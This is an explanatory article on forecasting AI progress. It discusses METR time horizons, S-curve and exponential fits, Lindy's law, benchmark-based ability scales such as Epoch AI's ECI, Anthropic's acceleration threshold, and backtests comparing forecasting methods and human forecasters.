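The figures for the first three models come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts relaying METR's results. Those for the two Claude Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR has revised its tasks and methods over time, so small differences between rows mean little.

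Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon when she made her forecasts in January 2026. By these estimates, a model had passed the implied limit before the paper appeared.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the low end of its 95% interval (5.3 to 66 hours) is above four hours. So is the estimate of a little over 7 hours that METR got after leaving out its public tasks. Errors in the human times don't reconcile the S-curve with these results either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would also multiply the fitted limit, leaving the ratios between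 horizons unchanged. A logistic curve can at most double after its turning point, and the measured horizon rose about sevenfold between mid-2025 and Opus 4.6.

The forecast with two S-curves did better because it projected fast growth until mid-2026, but it was probably also too low. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached a little under 7 hours in early July 2026. Opus 4.6 was probably well past that in February. METR's long-run exponential was too slow for the same reason, though it had no upper limit for new models to exceed.

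Progress since then is harder to judge because the tasks METR used for these models can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Progress could therefore slow at different times for different kinds of work, which a single S-curve can't represent.

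### How long should an unexplained trend last?

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects that people tend to expect the flattening around the time they make their forecast. He compares Ge and colleagues' paper to solar power forecasts that kept predicting a levelling off while installations kept growing, and to United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

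Alexander thinks that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand its cause. Aircraft speed records, for instance, rose through several generations of engines, and an engineer could have worked out roughly where the last one would reach its limit. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has lasted a years, the rule gives

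chance that it ends within t years = t / (a + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so a is 7. This makes the chance the trend ends within two years 2/9, or 22%, and the chance it ends within seven years 50%. He argues from this that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level should either offer a model of what will stop it or explain why the default shouldn't apply.

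This usefully corrects the habit of placing the turning point at the present, but the 22% is much less solid than it looks, because it depends on when the trend began. Alexander says AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and that start date would lower the chance to 18%. But he also says the trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. METR's horizons used to double about every seven months. In 2025 they doubled roughly every three and a half months, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If the faster trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was about a year and a half old in early 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years was 57%.

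The formula also assumes a particular Pareto distribution, a family of distributions in which very long durations are fairly common. The more general version is

chance that it ends within t years = 1 − (a / (a + t))^α

where a larger α makes long durations rarer. Alexander's figure uses α = 1. With α = 2 the chance is 40%, and with α = 0.5 it is 12%. He admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution even means in the case of AI, and seven years of a single trend can't tell us which α is right.

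Another assumption is that we are observing the trend at a random moment. In Alexander's example, a passer-by who reads a sign saying when a geyser last erupted has no reason to have arrived just before an eruption. But a recent jump or stall in scores often prompts people to ask whether AI progress is about to stop, so they aren't asking at a random moment. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a closely related rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. They say it could help to date a turning point when the start of the process is known, but they urge caution and cite published criticism of it.

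The 22% is the chance of any change of shape, including speeding up, so it can't be read as the chance of a plateau. If we don't know what causes a trend, we can't reliably estimate the probability that it will stop. None of this supports Ge and colleagues' turning point.

### Looking for a cause instead

Ge and colleagues start from an opposing view but reach a similar conclusion. They say the trend's future depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that this can be judged only with knowledge of the field.

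Kwa and colleagues discuss several factors that could change the pace of progress. Training models to act as agents may have brought a one-time boost that will fade. Limits on computing power should slow growth somewhat, while automating AI research would speed it up. They also note that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so there may be no limit to estimate by fitting an S-curve.

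*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases a forecast on one of these causes. It links time horizons to computing power, using OpenAI's spending since 2018 and the company's projections to 2030. With spending growth slowing as projected, it forecasts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper presents this mainly as an illustration, and the delay depends on how closely horizons follow computing power. Still, this forecast is easier to check than a fitted limit, because anyone can compare actual spending with the projections before growth in horizons slows.

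*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 estimates, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. Developers then can't keep raising its share so quickly.

Progress at Anthropic, at least, had not slowed by October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of the company, which found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for that finding because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

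## Does an ability scale settle how fast models are improving?

An ability scale has no maximum, so a forecaster can extrapolate ability without the trend running into 100%. But the forecaster still has to choose the trend's shape. Most people draw a straight line, but item response theory doesn't require one, and progress could instead be speeding up or levelling off. Even what counts as speeding up is disputable, because it depends on the size of a unit of ability, which scores alone can't determine.

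### Four trends for the same data

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, reanalyses METR's task results with a Bayesian IRT model. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then fits a trend line to those estimates, whereas the post estimates task difficulty, AI ability and the trend together. It assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people take to complete it, plus a random amount specific to that task, and that ability follows a curve over release dates.

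The post tries four curves. With a linear trend, ability rises by the same amount each year, so the time horizon grows exponentially. With a quadratic trend, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. A power law can curve upwards or downwards, though the fitted one curves upwards. The saturating trend is an S-curve that levels off at a maximum ability.

All four fit the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts are far apart. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities match actual success rates almost equally well.

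| Trend in ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 95% interval | 50% horizon reaches 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
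| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

The post treats a 125-year horizon as a possible threshold for the automated coder in forecasts by the AI Futures group. The linear and quadratic trends are 10 months apart at a one-month horizon and 31 months apart at 125 years. Growing from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings. On the linear trend, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so this growth takes almost four years. On the quadratic trend it takes 25 months, so the doubling time would have to average about 2.4 months.

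Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time horizon paper, replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. A refit with all the data still put the four trends within about 3 points of one another. It also showed a kink around the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Korenblit later fitted a line with one bend, allowing for errors in the human times, and the bend fell in early 2024. A method that mixes trends according to how well they predict gave the bent line 64% of the weight, which Korenblit considered only a slight preference for it.

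The measurements are too rough to do much better. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every 4.3 months, that interval covers 15 months of progress. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises all their horizons.

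### A typical task or a random one?

The post's other main claim concerns the 80% horizon, which can mean two things. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty for that length, or the length at which it solves 80% of tasks picked at random. These differ because tasks that take people equally long can be much easier or harder for AI.

For example, suppose that a third of one-hour tasks are easy for AI, a third are typical and a third are hard, with a gap of three logits between neighbouring groups. A model with an 80% chance of solving a typical task then has a 99% chance on an easy one and a 17% chance on a hard one, so it solves 65% of one-hour tasks overall. The hard tasks lower the average a lot, while the easy ones barely raise it because the model was already likely to solve them. The model would reach 80% overall on tasks that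 are about 1.4 logits easier. If halving the length makes a task half a logit easier, those tasks are less than a seventh as long. At 50%, the easy tasks raise the average as much as the hard ones lower it, so both definitions give the same horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. The post originally concluded that METR measures the typical version and therefore overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. Its summary says this moves forecasts by no more than about a year, but in its results the forecast date for a one-month horizon moves by 11 months under the quadratic trend and 20 months under the linear one.

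Kwa disagreed about what METR measures. METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task, so its success rate for one-hour tasks includes the unusually hard ones. This mix of difficulties flattens the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. METR's estimate was 42 minutes for what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 110 minutes for the post's typical version of the horizon and 5 for its random one. The post's writer conceded that METR's method doesn't measure the typical version, but doubted that it quite measures the random one either.

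Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task definition is the right one. But in Barry's own Bayesian model, recent leading models had 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates. Barry guessed that the post overstates how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Many human times are researchers' estimates, and the post counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time.

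METR has since tried to measure these errors. It found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though anything from 0% to 50% is plausible. The post's correction lowers them instead, so the claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long looks weak.

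The same errors probably inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons, because the longest recorded task times are likely to be too high. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by 30%, though the right reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or two months of progress. If it applies only to the newest models, it also makes the recent trend less steep, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from mistimed tasks.

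### Trends on Epoch AI's scale

Growth in benchmark-based ability also seems to have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they allowed the line to bend once, the slope rose from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold increase. Over three years, using the steeper slope instead of the overall average adds 0.42 units, which makes the final time horizon nearly five times longer under their conversion from ability to time horizons.

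They also tested their detector on simulated data. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace never changed, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A reported speed-up is therefore weak evidence of a real one. Even if the detector caught every real speed-up, a report would only raise someone's confidence from 50% to 72%. The real data fell just short of the detector's threshold, which was a twofold speed-up.

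A later analysis by Epoch AI gives better evidence that the pace changed. It covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. A line with one bend, on 8 April 2024, rises by 8.3 ECI points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. This line scored better than a straight one by about 5 points on the Akaike information criterion, and it also scored better in 90% of resampled datasets. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. However, Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one, not a smoothly accelerating curve, so the result is evidence against steady progress but doesn't show that the change was sudden.

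The date of the speed-up is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The whole interval falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that reasoning models caused the speed-up.

Epoch AI's September 2026 data suggest a way to reconcile the two. This analysis fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the other record-setters, without requiring the lines to meet. Reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the others gain 6. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points higher, about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that allows a bend but no jump would therefore tend to put the bend several months too early, even if nothing changed until September.

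As of 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, while the trend line for reasoning models had reached about 165. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because an earlier gap between records, from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, lasted three and a half months.

### One trend on two axes

A chart of the ECI shows a straight line, while a chart of time horizons in hours shows a curve shooting upwards. The two mostly show the same progress. Ho and colleagues convert between their ability scale and METR's horizons with the formula

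horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so steady growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, which doubles about every 4 months. The paper's main text gives 5 months, the figure implied by the low end of its interval for the yearly gain, but the calculation in a footnote gives 4.

The exponential also magnifies small differences in ability. Ho and colleagues forecast a 17-week horizon for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Starting from GPT-5's ability of 2.65 and adding 0.55 units a year reproduces both ends of the interval, but gives a central value of about 8 weeks. Doubling that to about 17 weeks requires ability to be about 0.2 units higher, which is roughly the spread among the ten best models at the time of the paper.

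The choice of axis can change how large a new model's improvement looks. Measured in hours, progress went from about 5 with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger gain than all previous AI progress on that scale. The same step was 5 points on the ECI, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

The explanation may lie more in how long harder tasks take people than in how AI improves. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, a model that improves by equal steps will handle exponentially longer tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) supports this. It estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It also estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 6 months.

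Sceptics of ability scales conclude that calling progress "linear" or "exponential" describes the scale it is plotted on rather than the progress itself. On the ECI, the size of each step depends on the logistic link function, and a different link function would change it. IQ scales have a similar problem, since nobody has shown that going from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

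Logits measure the odds of success, but they don't give ability a natural unit because benchmarks differ in discrimination. One ECI point adds 0.08 logits on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI, so the same gain in ability changes the odds by different amounts.

Hours are arguably more real as a unit than points on an ability scale, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But a model's horizon measures the human labour in a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR warns in its note on limitations that this is not how long an AI can work independently. A model with twice the horizon can attempt longer tasks, but it isn't necessarily worth twice as much to an employer.

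### When benchmark makers follow the models

Benchmark makers usually design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, so tests tend to get harder as models improve. An IRT fit can separate these two trends only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve. The assumption matters most when a new benchmark replaces an old one.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a new one has a difficulty of 6, both with a discrimination of 1. The best model's ability rises by one unit a year. Only the models from years 2 and 3 have scores on both benchmarks. The table shows the progress that two forecasters would infer from the same scores, one using a logistic link and the other a straight line between 0% and 100%. Each forecaster's first-year gain is set to 1.

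| Year | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Gain with logistic link | Gain with straight-line link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | | | |
| 1 | 88% | | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | | 27% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | | 50% | 1 | 0.6 |

The logistic link gives steady progress, while the straight-line link gives a slump followed by a recovery. In year 3, scores rise by 3 points on the old benchmark and 7 on the new one, so the second forecaster decides that a point on the new benchmark represents less than half as much ability as a point on the old one. Both equations fit all of these scores, so we can't use the fit to determine which forecaster is right.

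This example is extreme because it uses only two benchmarks, which overlap only where scores are near the top of one and the bottom of the other. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, many of which overlap in the middle of their ranges. Its long rise would probably survive a change of link function. But a 1.9-fold change in slope is a finer detail, and easier to create or remove by accident.

Benchmarks can change in subject as well as difficulty. If benchmark makers respond to reasoning models with more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the scale increasingly measures what those models do best. An apparent speed-up in general ability could then partly reflect the new mix of tests. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found no speed-up in an ability index built only from WeirdML, but did find one in the three measures weighted towards programming and mathematics. However,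 the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone unnoticed.

Time horizons may not provide an independent check, even though their units come from human working time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, between 2 and 30 minutes, coincides with the years when the trend appeared to speed up. Frontier models had left it by December 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes. But the flat stretch can't explain the whole trend, because horizons had passed 10 hours by early 2026.

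### Which forecasts survive a change of scale?

Some claims about progress don't depend on the ability scale's units. We can test whether a claim does by switching to a scale that ranks the models in the same order but stretches some gaps between them and shrinks others, then checking whether the claim still holds.

The forecast date for reaching a benchmark score passes this test. Suppose ability is 0, 1 and 2 in years 0, 1 and 2, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 1. Extending the straight line gives a score of 50% in year 4. Now replace each ability θ with exp(θ). The past values become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, the trend becomes exponential, and the benchmark's difficulty becomes 54.6. The new trend reaches 54.6 in year 4. The forecast is the same because we converted both the trend and the benchmark.

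However, this works only if the forecaster keeps the same trend. Someone who starts with 1, 2.7 and 7.4 and draws a straight line through the last two values gets year 12 instead. Drawing a straight line therefore gives different forecasts on different scales, so choosing a scale is another way of choosing a functional form. Forecasters can test this choice, unlike the true size of a unit, by checking whether past trends stayed straight on the scale. If they did, that is some reason to use the scale for forecasting.

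Claims that progress is accelerating depend on the choice of ability scale. For example, we could label each ability level with the date when the best model first reached it. This scale keeps record-setting models in the same order, but frontier ability on it always rises by exactly one year per year, so even a large speed-up on the ECI disappears.

| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
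| Model A is more able than model B | Yes |
| The best model will score 50% on a given benchmark by June 2028 | Yes, if we convert the trend and the benchmark together |
| One developer is eight months behind another | Yes |
| Ability rose twice as much this year as last year | No |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
| The pace suddenly doubled | Only if the new scale is smooth at that point |

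The lag between two developers doesn't depend on how much improvement a point represents, because it compares the dates on which they reached the same level. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025, and the first Chinese model to do so was GLM-5.1 in April 2026, a lag of eight months. The lag is still uncertain because the ability estimates have margins of error of a point or two.

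The last row of the table partly supports the 2024 speed-up. A smooth change of scale stretches differences in ability just below and just above a point by almost the same factor, so a sudden doubling of pace is still a doubling on the new scale when measured close to the break. The doubling could be an artefact of the scale only if the size of a unit changed abruptly at the same level of ability.

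A sudden change in benchmark design could also produce a break in the measured pace of improvement. The data contain too few record-setting models to measure the pace close to the break, so forecasters have to compare averages over a year or more on each side. Over periods that long, a gradual change in the size of the scale's unit could produce part of the difference.

### "Twice as fast" at Anthropic

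This problem now affects company policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if automation of that research is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold.

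According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

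Epoch AI's public data show that such a ratio depends heavily on where the period is divided. If we divide the reasoning era at GPT-5, the rate barely changes: the record rose by 14.8 points a year before GPT-5 and by 14.9 from then to Claude Fable 5. If we divide it at GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months later and scored only 0.3 points more, the rates are 12.8 and 18.2, a 1.4-fold speed-up. These rates are slopes between pairs of models, and a line fitted to all the records would be steadier, but this kind of data is not precise enough for a threshold of exactly two.

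METR didn't rely on the index alone, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from telling how much the conclusion depends on it. The scale could explain the whole 1.9-fold figure only if a point on Anthropic's index now represented about half as much ability as it did before October 2025, which seems a large change for such a short period. But the scale could easily explain part of the gap between 1.4 and 2, and that is enough to determine whether a company has crossed the threshold.

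## Which methods have predicted later scores best?

A curve can fit old scores well and still forecast badly. A *backtest* checks for this by fitting a method to the scores available at some past date and comparing its predictions with later scores.

The usual design is an *expanding window*. Suppose a benchmark has scores from 12 models. A forecaster sorts the models by release date and divides them into four groups of three. The forecaster fits a curve to the oldest group's scores to predict the second group's, then to the two oldest groups to predict the third, and then to the three oldest to predict the fourth. Each prediction uses only scores from older models, as in a real forecast.

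The misses are often summarised by the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = sqrt(average of (forecast − actual)²)

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large misses more weight because it squares each miss before averaging, so misses of 2, 4 and 12 points give an RMSE of 7.4, compared with a plain average of 6.

Backtests can make a method look more accurate than it is. Someone who tries twenty curves and reports the one with the lowest error has used the later scores to choose it.

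### Good fits and bad forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues give an example of why fit to past data is weak evidence. They fitted four methods to training runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ calculations, then predicted benchmark accuracy for larger runs. Two methods predicted accuracy directly from training compute. The other two predicted the model's loss, here a measure of how little probability it gives to the correct answer, and then converted loss to accuracy.

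| Method | RMSE on the runs used for fitting | Average miss on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curve with one bend | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Power law for log accuracy | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loss, then a logistic curve | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Loss, then a straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 |

The flexible curve fitted past scores best, but the simpler power law, which is the Gompertz curve described earlier in another form, predicted better on average. The logistic conversion also fitted past scores better than the straight line but predicted the larger runs slightly less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor predictions of both loss-based methods to compounding errors, since an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

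The power law predicted scores only slightly better than the flexible curve. Krajewski and colleagues compared the two on 12 benchmarks, and each curve had the lower average error on six.

### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most relevant backtest for forecasts by date. They compared six ways of predicting a model's score from its release date or training compute. They used 38 models and six benchmarks covering instruction following (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH and MUSR), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

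Two routes fit a logistic curve directly to the scores of frontier models. The other four use a straight line to predict the general ability of frontier models, then a logistic curve to convert ability into a score. They measure ability either by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, or by a common factor, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component).

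Pimpale and colleagues split the models into four groups by date and used an expanding window, counting only the prediction errors on frontier models. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Starting from the release date, going through the common factor cut the error by about a third, and going through Elo cut it by about a quarter. This supports extrapolating ability instead of raw scores, but it doesn't help in choosing between a straight line and a logistic curve, because all six routes end in a logistic curve. As with IRT, a straight line in ability over time becomes a logistic curve when converted to scores, so the routes from release date differ only in how they estimate that curve's slope and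 position. Part of the improvement may come from using more data, since the two-step routes fit the conversion to every available model, not just frontier models.

A separate test suggests that converting ability to a score is a large source of error. When Pimpale and colleagues used each new model's actual common factor and predicted only its score, the RMSE was still 6.8 points, and it was 8.0 with the actual Elo rating. Even a perfect forecast of ability would therefore probably have left errors of several points, though these figures aren't strictly comparable with the table because they cover all models, not just the frontier.

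The rankings are shaky because each group contained only nine or ten models, few of them on the frontier, and some test periods lasted just two months. The 19.7-point error for the route from compute through Elo may be partly due to these small samples. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 is too small to matter much. The backtest also doesn't show how any of the routes would do over two or three years.

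### How the January 2026 forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecasts, published in February 2025, on Elo ratings because almost every leading public model had one, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the common factor. They made separate forecasts for models with simple tools and models with the best available tools. The results in the last column come from Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025.

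| Benchmark | Forecast, simple tools | Forecast, best tools | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | | 1.13 |

The best-tools forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, the forecast was much too low, although the actual result covers only five of the seven tasks. The simple-tools forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are hard to check because nobody seems to have published results for later models with the same simple tools.

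The RE-Bench forecast put the date for reaching a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval was suitably wide and contained the actual date, but a range of almost eight years is little help to anyone planning safeguards.

A general speed-up from reasoning models could explain why the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low, but it should also have pushed SWE-bench Verified above its forecast, and that score came in below. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their predictions to models from before reasoning training, and warned that the new methods could make progress faster than forecast. The Cybench result was 0.85 logits higher than predicted. Adding the same amount to the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have raised it from 87% to 94% and more than doubled the miss.

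Better tools could explain the low forecasts equally well. Developers had put much less effort into tools for Cybench than for SWE-bench, so even the "best tools" forecast for Cybench started from results that were easy to improve. METR had also made little effort to get the best performance out of models on RE-Bench. Newer training methods probably explain some of the misses on these two benchmarks, but the results can't separate their effect from the effect of better tools.

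The SWE-bench miss may have more to do with the ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that models could reach 100%, but Epoch AI's estimate of the benchmark's error rate implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%. Multiplying the 87% forecast by that ceiling gives 78% to 83%, and the actual score of 80.9% is near the middle of that range. Refitting the curve with the lower ceiling would also make it steeper and give a somewhat higher forecast, so the correction is less accurate than it looks. The ceiling probably explains part of the miss, and chance could explain some of it too.

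### Eight trends on four ability scales

Pimpale and colleagues assumed that ability rises in a straight line over time. Epoch AI tested that assumption in April 2026 by comparing eight trends.

| Trend | Equation or description |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | the data decide whether and where it bends |
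| Line with a logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × exp(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI fitted these trends to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices it built with item response theory, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. If the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, the horizon itself grows much faster than exponentially.

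The backtests started with only four or five data points for each curve. Epoch AI fitted all eight trends, measured their errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Before running the comparison, Epoch AI chose the RMSE over the six months after each cutoff as its main measure. Six months was a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having only a short record to test against.

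Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted later scores best across the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. In this fit, reasoning models had a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. A single line for all models did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

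To test the rankings, Epoch AI left out single observations, or blocks covering a tenth of the record, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted among the best performers. Several accelerating curves did well by this standard on individual measures, so the comparison is stronger evidence that a single line rose too slowly than that two lines are the right replacement.

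The main reason not to rely too heavily on the two lines is that they depend on hindsight. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because the first such model came out that September. Epoch AI's test shows that the split was useful once reasoning models existed, but a forecaster still wouldn't know when the next such change would come. The six-month test periods also overlap heavily, so they mostly retest the same change.

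The ability scales may also reflect hindsight. Epoch AI took ECI values from its current database, where later results may have changed older models' values. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this by recalculating their common factor at each cutoff from the data available at the time.

Epoch AI's comparison also provides little evidence about a possible slowdown. It included no S-curve, and the five curved trends could bend only upwards, so only the two separate lines and the line with a bend could have shown slower progress. The test also covered only predictions of ability, so it didn't measure errors from converting ability into a benchmark score.

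Ho and colleagues ran a simpler backcast on an earlier version of Epoch AI's scale. They fitted a straight line to frontier ability up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. Actual ability was slightly higher than the line predicted. The line fell further short when they included the sparse data from before 2023, because those data made it less steep.

The September 2024 start date was a deliberately hard test because it came just before reasoning models appeared. Every model that set a new ability record after that was a reasoning model. The line still missed only slightly, which is encouraging, but one forecast from one start date doesn't show how large the error would typically be.

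### How did human forecasters do?

People can consider factors that a fitted curve ignores, such as a new training method or a developer's priorities. AI Digest, a publication on AI, ran a survey in which 421 participants predicted benchmark results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
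| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores as the survey was starting. On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, and Cybench accounted for half of the total error.

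The survey and the Elo method made similar errors on two of the three benchmarks they both forecast. Both were 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and both were too low on Cybench, the survey by 20 points and the Elo method by 16. The survey was much more accurate on RE-Bench. Three benchmarks are too few to show that people forecast better than the formula, but the errors on Cybench suggest that its result was hard to predict with either method.

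Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that participants gave. On Cybench, many participants expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. Others called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some participants explicitly used an S-curve and forecast about 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. The S-curve may have been reasonable, but scores rose more slowly than they expected.

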